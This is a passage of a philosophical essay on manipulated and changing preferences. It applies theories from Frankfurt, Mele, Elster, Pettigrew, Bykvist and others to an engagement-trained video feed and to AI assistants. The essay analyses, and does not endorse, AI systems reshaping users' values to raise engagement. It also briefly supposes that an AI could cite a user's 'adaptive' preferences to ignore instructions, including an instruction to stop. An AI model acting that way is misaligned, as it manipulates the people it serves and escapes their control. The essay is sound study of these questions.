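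One difficulty is that if a first-order desire needs the backing of a second-order one, the second-order desire seems to need the backing of a third, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. That stops the regress, but it doesn't show where the decisiveness came from.

The second-order desire may also be a product of manipulation. In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, McKenna (2012) quotes Robert Kane's example from B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. The founder of a utopian community boasts that its members can do whatever they want. He has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. They are wholehearted and satisfied and have the wills they want to have, so they pass Frankfurt's test easily. A feed could produce the same result without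 anyone planning it. A viewer who regrets her 90 minutes may delete the app, so training for long-term viewing would favour clips that make people feel good about watching.

Frankfurt accepts this consequence. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a later essay in which Frankfurt says that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, how he came to have it makes no difference to his responsibility. But in a footnote to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt imagines that somebody deliberately made the willing addict addicted, and says they may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who each flip a switch for the same light, unaware of each other. By the same reasoning, Nadia's approval of her new taste would not excuse the company that gave it to her.

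### Asking how the endorsement arose

Gerald Dworkin's early reply was to add a condition about the endorsement itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains, he held that a person who identifies with her motives still lacks autonomy if others have influenced that identification too decisively. But "too decisively" is hard to define. If it means that we would no longer regard the identification as her own, the test is circular, because "her own" is what we were trying to define.

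Suppose Nadia's gladness came partly from clips of people praising gossip as a healthy way to unwind. Dworkin's condition disqualifies her endorsement only if showing her those clips was manipulation, and we can't use the condition to find that out. A designer could avoid this circularity by listing forbidden methods, such as lies and subliminal images, but the feed used neither.

John Christman instead leaves the judgement to the person. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes two versions of Christman's test. In the original, a desire is autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and her approval didn't result from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. In the revised version, a desire is autonomous only if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically and at length, knowing how it arose.

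A company could run a test like this by showing Nadia a record of how her feed changed over the year, which clips it tried on her, and how much viewing time each change gained. The taste would count as hers if she didn't mind, but not if she felt used. Two people with identical feeds could get different verdicts, which seems right, and nobody would have to define manipulation first.

However, Weimer objects that Nadia's reaction depends on her present state of mind, which the manipulator may have shaped. If brainwashers implant a desire along with a relaxed attitude to brainwashing, their victim will approve of what they did. So a thorough manipulator would do better on this test than a clumsy one. After a year of clips about how clever and helpful recommenders are, Nadia might not mind that one had influenced her preferences.

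### The same values, implanted overnight

Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known argument that history matters. In his example, Ann is a tireless philosopher who built up her devotion to work over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight without her consent. Beth then works as hard as Ann does and endorses her new values on reflection. If Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't, the difference can't lie in their present values, because those are the same.

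Mele's positive account, as Weimer reports it, disqualifies a value if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess her values critically, and as a result is now practically unable to get rid of it. Mele makes an exception if the person arranged the bypassing herself or already had values that would support the new one. This exception would cover someone who had always wanted to be less anxious and was made calmer by surgery.

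Whether the feed bypassed Nadia's judgement is debatable, since she saw every clip and could have thought about it but never did. Mele's account does not disqualify the taste either way, because she could shed it within weeks.

Weimer argues that a good origin isn't enough. In another of Mele's examples, an addiction specialist carefully decides to become addicted to heroin to study the experience. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and wants to stop, but can't. Weimer adds a second addict who has the willpower to quit but is so absorbed in the drug that she never considers whether she should. Neither addict controls her desire any longer.

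This doesn't mean that people must be able to drop their values at will. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other, and we don't usually conclude that his convictions weren't his own. Weimer suggests that we might start to doubt it if someone had shown him good evidence that the Bible passages he relied on were forgeries and he had been unable to take it in. On this view, a person must be able to notice a good reason to reconsider a desire, and to change the desire if she decides she should. A feed that fills every idle minute could damage her ability to notice such reasons without affecting her ability to change the desire. This condition would be easier to check than most conditions philosophers have proposed. Researchers could give heavy users a reason to cut back, such as a record of the sleep they had lost, and see whether they weighed it.

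Those who think only a person's present state matters have several replies to Mele. The boldest is to accept that Beth's new values are as much her own as Ann's are. McKenna calls this a hard-line reply. It has more support than it first seems to, because nobody chooses the earliest causes of her values, and McKenna doubts that most people could drop most of theirs at will. His own concern for his wife's welfare, for example, isn't up to him at the moment. If causes outside Beth's control disqualify her values, anyone who defends Ann's has to explain why upbringing and temperament don't disqualify them. The alternative, which McKenna calls a soft-line reply, is to find a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes.

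Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, argues that this difference lies in the person's present psychology. An action is her own if it comes from a coherent mind, meaning that an ideal narrator who knew all her mental states could tell an intelligible story about why she did it. The story has to draw on her memories and plans as well as her motive. If a hypnotist makes Larry, a law-abiding man, rob a bank, the narrator could tell no such story, because nothing else in Larry's mind fits the robbery. Harry robs banks regularly, and the hypnotist only makes his usual reasons more vivid. Matheson thinks the robbery is Harry's own, just as it would be if a motivational poster had prompted him.

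Matheson applies this to a case of Mele's in which brainwashers give a very kind woman a serial killer's values overnight, and she murders her neighbour. She still remembers a lifetime of kindness, so on Matheson's account her mind is incoherent and the murder isn't hers. If the brainwashers had also given her false memories to match her new values, her mind would be coherent, but Matheson thinks she would no longer be the same person.

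The killing probably gives that story some of its force. Another of Mele's examples is Phil, a kind man who doesn't believe that anyone deserves praise or blame. Surgeons change this belief overnight, and the next morning he helps build houses for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny that he is responsible for this good deed. Mele uses Phil to argue against a different theory, but the example also suggests that an implanted attitude can still be a person's own. It seems to matter how far the new attitude departs from what the person already valued.

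These arguments also depend on how quickly values change, which limits what we can learn from them about AI. Mele's current condition for losing responsibility requires that very recent manipulation changed the person's values "suddenly and radically". Matheson's test detects an implanted value because it clashes with older memories. Neither would catch a feed that changed someone's values over a year. Nadia remembers enjoying one gossip clip, then a few more, then a series, and an ideal narrator would have no trouble with the story. If the dean's brainwashers had worked on Beth for ten minutes a day, she would probably remember growing fonder of philosophy. Mele's condition only covers when responsibility is missing, so a taste that doesn't meet it isn't necessarily authentic. A gradual change may be just as large as a sudden one, and the usual examples give us little guidance on how to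 judge it.

### The fox and the grapes

The members of Skinner's community want only what they can have, and people often come to do the same without a founder to condition them. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Like economists who worry about endogenous preferences, Elster doubts that satisfying wants counts in favour of an arrangement that produced them. By this standard, Nadia's contentment is poor evidence that her feed is good.

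Elster doesn't object when people deliberately train themselves to want what they can get, as the Stoics recommended. He calls this character planning. The fox's preference, by contrast, changes without his awareness. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar view held by the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to unconscious influences because they leave people with preferences whose causes they can't correctly understand. On this view, learning and character planning are acceptable, but induced addiction isn't.

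One of Elster's ways of telling adaptation from learning is to restore the missing option. A preference that someone formed only because an option was out of reach should reverse when the option comes back, but a preference based on experience should not. Nadia's opinion of running clips looks like sour grapes, since she began to call them dull after they disappeared from her feed. Unlike the fox, though, she could have searched for them at any time. The company could put the clips back for a month and see whether she watches them. The result might still be hard to interpret, because a strong habit can also stop someone from returning to an old interest.

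Martha Nussbaum made the idea central to debates about poverty and gender. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them to better jobs, and Jayamma did not protest because she accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that a just society can't only satisfy the preferences people have. It should secure a list of central capabilities, including health, education and control over one's environment, whether or not people have learned to ask for them. This approach avoids tracing the causes of each preference, but it requires a view about what every human life needs. An hour and a half of gossip probably doesn't conflict with that view unless it starts to harm Nadia's health or friendships.

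Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to prefer swimming has not made a mistake, and it would be odd to tell her she really wants to run. Bruckner separates good adaptations from bad ones by whether the person endorses them. That seems right for the swimmer, but the test has the same weakness as Frankfurt's, because a feed can produce the endorsement along with the preference.

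In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns that development workers who label poor women's preferences "adaptive" may treat the women as incapable of choosing, when they are making the best bargain they can among bad options. A woman who eats less than her husband may know that she is hungry but need to keep her family's support. Khader reserves the label for preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed under bad conditions, and that they would probably give up under better ones. Even then, she recommends working with people to change their conditions rather than overriding their choices.

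Her warning applies even more strongly to an AI. A system that is allowed to discount any request it classifies as adaptive has an excuse to ignore instructions that conflict with its goals, including an instruction to stop. It could tell Nadia, for example, that she only wants to delete the app because her friends shamed her into it.

### What makes an influence manipulative

All these tests examine the person's desire. Accounts of manipulation examine the influence, and they may give a different answer about the same event.

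Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The secrecy matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't notice, and may fail to resist it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which reports this definition, points out that it is hard to say what has to be hidden for an influence to count as covert. Users may not know that a system is operating, how it chooses, or how its developers trained it. Nadia knows that a system is operating but not how it was trained. If the company explained its training objective on a help page, the influence would become less covert, but her feed would stay the same. Asking users whether a system has influenced them isn't reliable, since the question may prompt them to say yes.

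Manipulation does not always seem to be hidden; a friend may guilt-trip you openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely.

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they should ideally be. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives a fitting example, in which you tell someone about recent plane crashes because you don't want them to board a plane. Everything you say may be true, and your motive may be obvious, but you are trying to make them more afraid than the risk justifies. The cliff-hangers would be manipulative in this sense if they made Nadia want the next clip more than it was worth wanting. Someone then has to decide how much it was worth. Noggle's original account uses the manipulator's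 own ideals, so a person who sincerely shares the fear he spreads isn't manipulating anyone. A feed has no such ideals, so its designers would have to supply them.

In the 2022 paper *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator wants to produce an effect in someone and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons they might have for it. This describes Nadia's feed very well, because its training score depends only on how long she watches. On Klenk's account, manipulation doesn't require a hidden aim or a wish to do harm. A drawback is that the account seems to apply to nearly every system that developers train on engagement alone, even when the system happens to show people things they have good reason to watch.

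*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* doesn't choose one definition. It proposes four features that a definition for AI might use:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would raise the system's reward in training, though a badly trained system may never act on this.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it were planning for the effect. One idea is to change how people respond and see whether it adapts. If Nadia stopped reacting to cliff-hangers and the feed switched to some other trick that kept her watching, that would be evidence of intent.
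- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The paper classes influence that people know about and accept as persuasion, and influence that they know about but don't accept as coercion.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off. Without this feature, a tutoring program that reorders maths exercises to change what pupils believe could count as manipulative. With it, somebody has to decide which changes are bad, and that is often a political question.

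Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because companies keep their recommenders private. When the paper appeared in 2023, Twitter had published parts of its recommendation code but not the trained model's weights.

### The verdicts on Nadia

The first nine rows concern Nadia's desire, and the last four concern what the feed did to her.

| Test or account | What decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
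| She wants the desire to move her | She is glad of it | Her own |
| Her endorsement is free of manipulation | Whether the clips praising gossip were manipulative | Open |
| She would accept the desire if she knew its history | Her reaction to the full record | Her own if she shrugs |
| It did not bypass her judgement and become impossible to shed | She could lose it within weeks | Not disqualified |
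| She can still reconsider it | Whether she responds to reasons to cut back | Her own if she does |
| It fits her memories, values and plans | The taste grew gradually | Her own |
| It isn't sour grapes | Her dislike of running clips began after they disappeared | Suspect |
| She endorses the adaptation | She is glad of it | Worth satisfying |
| It is compatible with basic capabilities and flourishing | Whether 90 minutes a day costs her health or friends | Probably acceptable |
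| Hidden influence | She doesn't know the feed's purpose, and it exploits a weakness | Manipulation, if a feed can have intentions |
| Faulty state of mind | Whether cliff-hangers make her want clips too much | Manipulation if they do |
| Indifference to reasons | The training score ignores her reasons | Manipulation |
| Four features | Incentive present, purpose partly hidden, intent untested, harm disputed | No single verdict |

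Nadia's desire for gossip passes most of the tests, while most accounts of manipulation count against the feed. Both can be right, just as the desire of Frankfurt's willing addict can be his own even if the person who addicted him did wrong. A designer can therefore decide whether to respect Nadia's request for gossip today separately from whether to reward the feed for having produced it. It seems reasonable to keep showing her the clips, since refusing would treat her in the way Khader warns against, but to exclude any viewing that comes from her changed taste from the feed's training score, as Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives would.

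Companies could also ask people directly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account. It could later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. A year ago, Nadia would probably have said 10 minutes a day, and today she might say 90. Meta earns more if she says 90, so it has a reason to delay asking until the feed has changed what she wants.

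## Whose preferences count when a person changes over time

People's preferences change even when nobody manipulates them. They start careers, emigrate, have children and grow old, and their values tend to shift to suit their new lives. An assistant that treated every change as damage would disregard what a woman of forty had learned since she was twenty. But a helper still has to decide whether to follow a person's earlier or later preferences, and philosophers have mostly studied that question in cases without a manipulator.

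### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's best-known example is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, he has lost them and asks her to revoke the document.

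Parfit thinks a wife should refuse when her husband, now older, asks her to break a promise she made to him when he was young. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that this is puzzling because the person who received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit's answer is that the older man is, in a morally important sense, a different person, so he can't release his wife from a promise she made to the younger one. This depends on how closely the two selves are connected by shared memories, beliefs and values, and that connection comes in degrees.

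This reasoning seems to support the Alice who asked for a diet, since she foresaw the later request and told her helper to refuse it. But Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argues that weak connections between a person's earlier and later selves can make past commitments less binding. If the older nobleman is almost a stranger to his younger self, he can question the younger man's right to give away his land.

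The young man's case is also more persuasive because the peasants need the land and many readers share his ideals. Suppose instead that a young conservative makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he later becomes a socialist. If it seems right for her to break that promise, we were probably siding with the socialist ideals in the original case, not with the earlier self. An assistant that isn't supposed to judge its user's ideals can't use them to choose between the user's earlier and later selves.

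Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, report a simpler answer from the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who thinks people should always act on their current preferences, even if this stops a later self from getting what it wants. This rule is clear enough for someone making a single choice, but it is less useful to a helper who stays for years, because whoever is giving the instructions always has the current preferences. The helper would side with the young man on the day of the promise and then switch to the old man on the day of the request.

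### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew looks for a compromise. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, who may value different things. The current self makes the decisions on behalf of all of them, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. The overall utility of a possible future s is

U(s) = α₁·U₁(s) + α₂·U₂(s) + … + αₙ·Uₙ(s)

where Uᵢ(s) is how much the person's self at time i values that future. The weights αᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. To compare options, the person works out U for each future an option might lead to, multiplies it by how likely that future now seems, and adds up the results.

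One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer for her local council. She values directing her own work, and police officers have little chance to do that. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity and like her life more than she would have as a conservation officer. Her past and present selves rate the police life at 2, and her future police self rates it at 18. All her selves rate the conservation life at 6. If w is the weight given to her future self, the police life scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w.

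| Weight on her future self | Police | Conservation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
| 25% | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| One third | 7.3 | 6 | Police |

Raising the weight from a tenth to a third reverses the decision, although nothing else about Aneri or the jobs has changed.

Giving all three selves equal weight can imply that a person should learn to like being oppressed, which Pettigrew finds intolerable. Suppose the same numbers describe someone in an oppressive society. Her past and present selves rate life under the oppression at 2, but a future self who had learned to like it would rate it at 18. If she campaigned and made the society less oppressive, every self would rate the result at 6. Learning to like the oppression therefore gets the higher average rating.

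Pettigrew responds that a person may give no weight to selves whose values are morally abhorrent. He also suggests that she give selves less weight the further their values are from her present ones, at least on matters relevant to the decision. This fits Parfit's idea that people have more reason to care about selves they are closely connected to.

Another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando, faces a smaller version of the nobleman's problem. He can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he expects to prefer giving the money to his children once he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should commit, however strongly the retired Fernando would object, because a more extreme future self would get less weight. This reasoning works only if the weight falls quickly enough. In Aneri's case, the threshold is 4/(k − 2), where k is her future self's rating of the police life.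 If k rises from 18 to 34, the threshold falls from a quarter to an eighth, so a future self whose weight was at the threshold would stay there only if its weight also halved.

The formula also doesn't specify who chooses the weights. Pettigrew accepts some obligations, such as giving extra weight to a past self whose sacrifices benefit the present one, but otherwise he leaves people free to decide. An AI could therefore manipulate Aneri's weights without changing her values, by encouraging her to identify with the police officer she might become. Like Harms's minute-by-minute baseline, measuring distance from the current self also misses gradual influence.

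Pettigrew accepts that the answer can depend on how finely someone describes the possible outcomes. He recommends enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves will ever care about, which would be hard for Aneri or an assistant to provide in practice.

### Letting each self judge its own life

Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) avoids weights. It describes someone who is deciding whether to marry and will end up preferring whichever option they didn't choose. If they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideals that their marriage can't meet. If they stay single, they will have lower standards and wish they had married.

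| The person's attitude | Towards the married life | Towards the single life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | **−2** | 0 |
| If they stay single | 8 | **6** |

Bykvist counts only the figures in bold, which show how the person would feel about each life while living it. The single life is better, by 6 to −2. The 8 doesn't count, because it is the opinion of someone who never married. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist had already reached the same conclusion about what it is prudent to do.

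This rule can overrule a preference the person would have whichever life they lived. Suppose that while living the first of two lives, they would rate the first at 0 and the second at −2, and that while living the second, they would rate the first at 8 and the second at 6. They would prefer the first life in both cases, but Bykvist's rule favours the second, by 6 to 0. He accepts this because the person would like the second life while living it, but would be indifferent to the first while living that one.

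But applied to Bob, the same rule favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist, because the converted Bob would rate his life at 100 and the natural Bob would rate his at 10. Bykvist can resist this conclusion because he assumes the preferences he counts are already rational, autonomous and authentic. Some other test must therefore exclude the manipulated ones, and the available tests do not reliably exclude values that someone has implanted slowly.

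Bykvist's rule also ignores what people care about beyond their own time. Moreno (2025) argues this in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, in reply to a paper that applies the rule to periods within one life. A young woman who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old. She probably doesn't mind whether her older self gets any, so it seems right to ignore her present taste when planning for her old age. The nobleman is different because, as a young man, he does mind what happens to the land later.

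Suppose the young nobleman rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at −10, while the older man rates giving it away at −4 and keeping it at 6. If only the older man's feelings about his own years count, his wife should revoke the document. If both sets of ratings count equally, giving the land away totals 6 and keeping it totals −4, so she should refuse. Moreno sees no good reason to exclude the young man's concern just because it is about the future. According to Moreno, Bykvist allows that such concerns may affect the value of a whole life, though not how well someone is doing at a particular time.

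Bykvist distinguishes wants that are conditional on their own persistence from wants that aren't. A person who wants grapes next year may want them only if they still like grapes then. Ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. Someone can want to be honest and healthy in ten years even if they have become dishonest and lazy by then. An assistant could ask which kind of want lies behind an instruction. Alice's original request plainly expressed an unconditional want, since she told the assistant to refuse her if she changed her mind. It is still unclear whether she had the authority to bind her later self.

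Carroll and colleagues suspect that when preferences change, there may be no definitive answer to what is best. They add that people still manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should take priority.

### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

Pettigrew's and Bykvist's views both require knowing how a future self would rate its life. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) casts doubt on whether anyone can know this. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what a kind of life is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes their core preferences. One of her examples is having a first child. A prospective parent can't work out the value of parenthood by imagining it, and doesn't know which preferences they will have once the child arrives. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to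 discover what that life is like.

If Paul is right, an assistant can't settle such a choice by following the earlier self's preferences, because the earlier self has no informed view of the new life. Tomašev and colleagues cite her work as a reason not to anchor people to their current values, since doing so may prevent experiences that often change values.

Strohmaier and Messerli review several replies. One is that other people's reports are good enough. In their illustration of Pettigrew's approach, 40 per cent of similar parents rate parenthood at 2 and the other 60 per cent rate it at 4, so its expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Another reply is that transformative experiences aren't special. Mathony and Messerli compared studies of how well people predict their future happiness, and found that people were wrong about as often with ordinary experiences as with transformative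 ones.

Reuter and Messerli argue that not knowing what parenthood will feel like may not matter enough to prevent a rational choice about having a child. Suppose someone gives 40 per cent of the weight to their partner's wishes, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to the experience of parenthood. If the partner wants a child and the two options are financially equal, having a child scores at least 0.575. Remaining childless scores only 0.425 even if the experience counts entirely in its favour. Reuter and Messerli found that people often give the experience too little weight for it to block a decision. Other researchers replied that people may do this only because the experience is so hard to evaluate.

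An AI with records of many parents could probably make a better forecast than someone deciding whether to have a child. Paul would object that a choice based on such statistics isn't authentic, because the person hasn't grasped for themselves what the new life would be like. Even a perfect forecast would only show how satisfied the person would be by a parent's standards, not whether they should use those standards to decide today.

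Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about slower changes that people work towards. A student might take a music class because she hopes to appreciate classical music. She doesn't yet value it as music lovers do, or she wouldn't need the class, but she isn't there only for the grade. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they are based on a value she anticipates but can only partly grasp. The student wants to improve on her present taste, so an assistant that catered to it by replacing the symphonies with songs she already likes would defeat the purpose of the class.

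A company could describe almost any change in its users as growth of this kind. Nadia never tried to acquire the taste for gossip that her feed gave her. Callard's student started the change herself, keeps working at it, and can stop if it isn't leading where she hoped. A designer could check those facts more easily than whether the new taste is better. But they can't be requirements for every acceptable change, because few parents set out to acquire the values that parenthood gives them.

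### When an intervention changes the judge

A person's approval afterwards is a flawed test of whether someone has helped them change, because the change can shape the standards they judge it by. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. They consider a nudge acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein later pointed out the problem, and *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates it with a government that nudges someone into adopting a child. The person had preferred to remain childless but comes to love the child, and then approves of the nudge by standards it helped to create, as Alice does after the soothing.

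Pettigrew gives a second case to show that the obvious fix, requiring approval both before and after the change, isn't enough. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the child-free life and the second for life as a parent. The weighted scores are those of the person before the decision, who gives their present self three quarters of the weight and their future self one quarter.

| | Happy parent | Unhappy parent |
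|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the decision | 12 and 8 | 120 and 128 |
| Ratings after adopting | 4 and 128 | 8 and 12 |
| Approves of the nudge beforehand | No | Yes |
| Approves of the nudge afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted scores | 12 and 38 | 120 and 99 |

The unhappy parent ranks parenthood first both before and after adopting, but adopting makes them value both lives much less. If they had remained childless, they would have felt slight regret but rated their life at 120. Pettigrew therefore applies the before-and-after test to the weighted scores instead of the separate ratings. Under this test, the nudge is allowed in the first case but not in the second.

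The first verdict is hard to accept. The test favours adoption even if the future happy parent gets a weight of only one in thirty, so a very small concern for someone's future self would let the government steer them into parenthood against their present wishes. Bob would be better protected, because for a single exposure to conspiracy content, the influenced Bob needs a weight above 55 per cent before the test favours converting him over leaving him alone. This difference comes entirely from the numbers in the two examples, so the test is only as reliable as the helper's estimates.

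Pettigrew also cares about who does the nudging. Some people have never set their weights, and there may be no fact about how they would set them. He thinks a government that nudged them into a life-changing choice would be abusing its power to shape its citizens' goals, as it would if it put party propaganda in schools. He extends the objection to other actors with great power over someone's life. That could well include a company whose assistant a person consults all day.

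### Asking people how they want to change

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 series of posts, looks at how a person's values change instead of which self approves of the change. Ammann ties legitimacy to self-determination, arguing that a change is less legitimate the more the process undermines the person's ability to direct it. A music student can question the class and leave, while someone under the control of a cult may no longer be able to question the cult.

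On Ammann's account, an AI could err in two opposite ways. It could cause illegitimate change, for instance by making people more predictable so that its predictions come true. It could also prevent legitimate change by holding people to a simplified version of their values and leaving them less room to develop. An assistant that refused to let Callard's student hear anything unfamiliar would make the second error. Self-determination comes in degrees, though, so a designer would still have to decide how much is enough for a change to be legitimate. New parents have little control over how their values change, yet few people would call that change illegitimate.

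Franklin and colleagues propose considering people's own views about how their preferences should change. They distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what to want, from "preference-change preferences", which are about how wants come about. A person could welcome a new preference and still object to the method that produced it. Alice might tell her assistant that it may use new medical evidence to change her mind about her diet, but not reassurance. The assistant could follow that instruction without deciding whether salads are better for her.

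Pettigrew's example of Giang shows why it is useful to know a person's meta-preferences. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to care slightly more about frivolity. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. An assistant that served only his present tastes would keep recommending serious company, but one that knew his meta-preference could suggest that he see Gail.

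Franklin and colleagues also recommend some preferences for people to have about how their preferences change. They see strong reason to want methods of change that aren't manipulative, serve the person's interests and help with the person's goals. But these conditions assume that we can already recognise manipulation and know the person's interests, and asking people how they want to change was largely meant to help us do both.

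People who disagree about an outcome may still agree on how it should come about. The young nobleman and the older one would presumably both object if someone changed their politics with lies or drugs. But they would probably disagree about how the years between them had changed him. The young man would say that comfort had corrupted him, and the older man would say that he had learned from experience. If the wife asked each of them how his values ought to change, she could get two different answers and would again have to choose between them.

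One way to avoid this is to treat preferences about change like a constitution, which people can amend only by its own procedure. If Alice's rules exclude reassurance, the assistant can't use reassurance to get her to allow it and then rely on her permission. This stops an AI from loosening the rules before exploiting them, and it doesn't require a further level of preferences to decide which rules apply.

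The constitutional approach also gives great power to whichever rules come first. A member of a cult might sincerely want never to let outside arguments change her mind, and then nothing a friend said could legitimately persuade her to leave. Ammann's account gives a better answer if the cult has damaged her ability to question it, but the judgement that it has done so doesn't come from her own meta-preferences. Asking people how they want to change therefore raises the same problem about their meta-preferences. There may be less disagreement about those, which would make the question worth asking, but a helper still needs a standard for deciding whose answer to trust.
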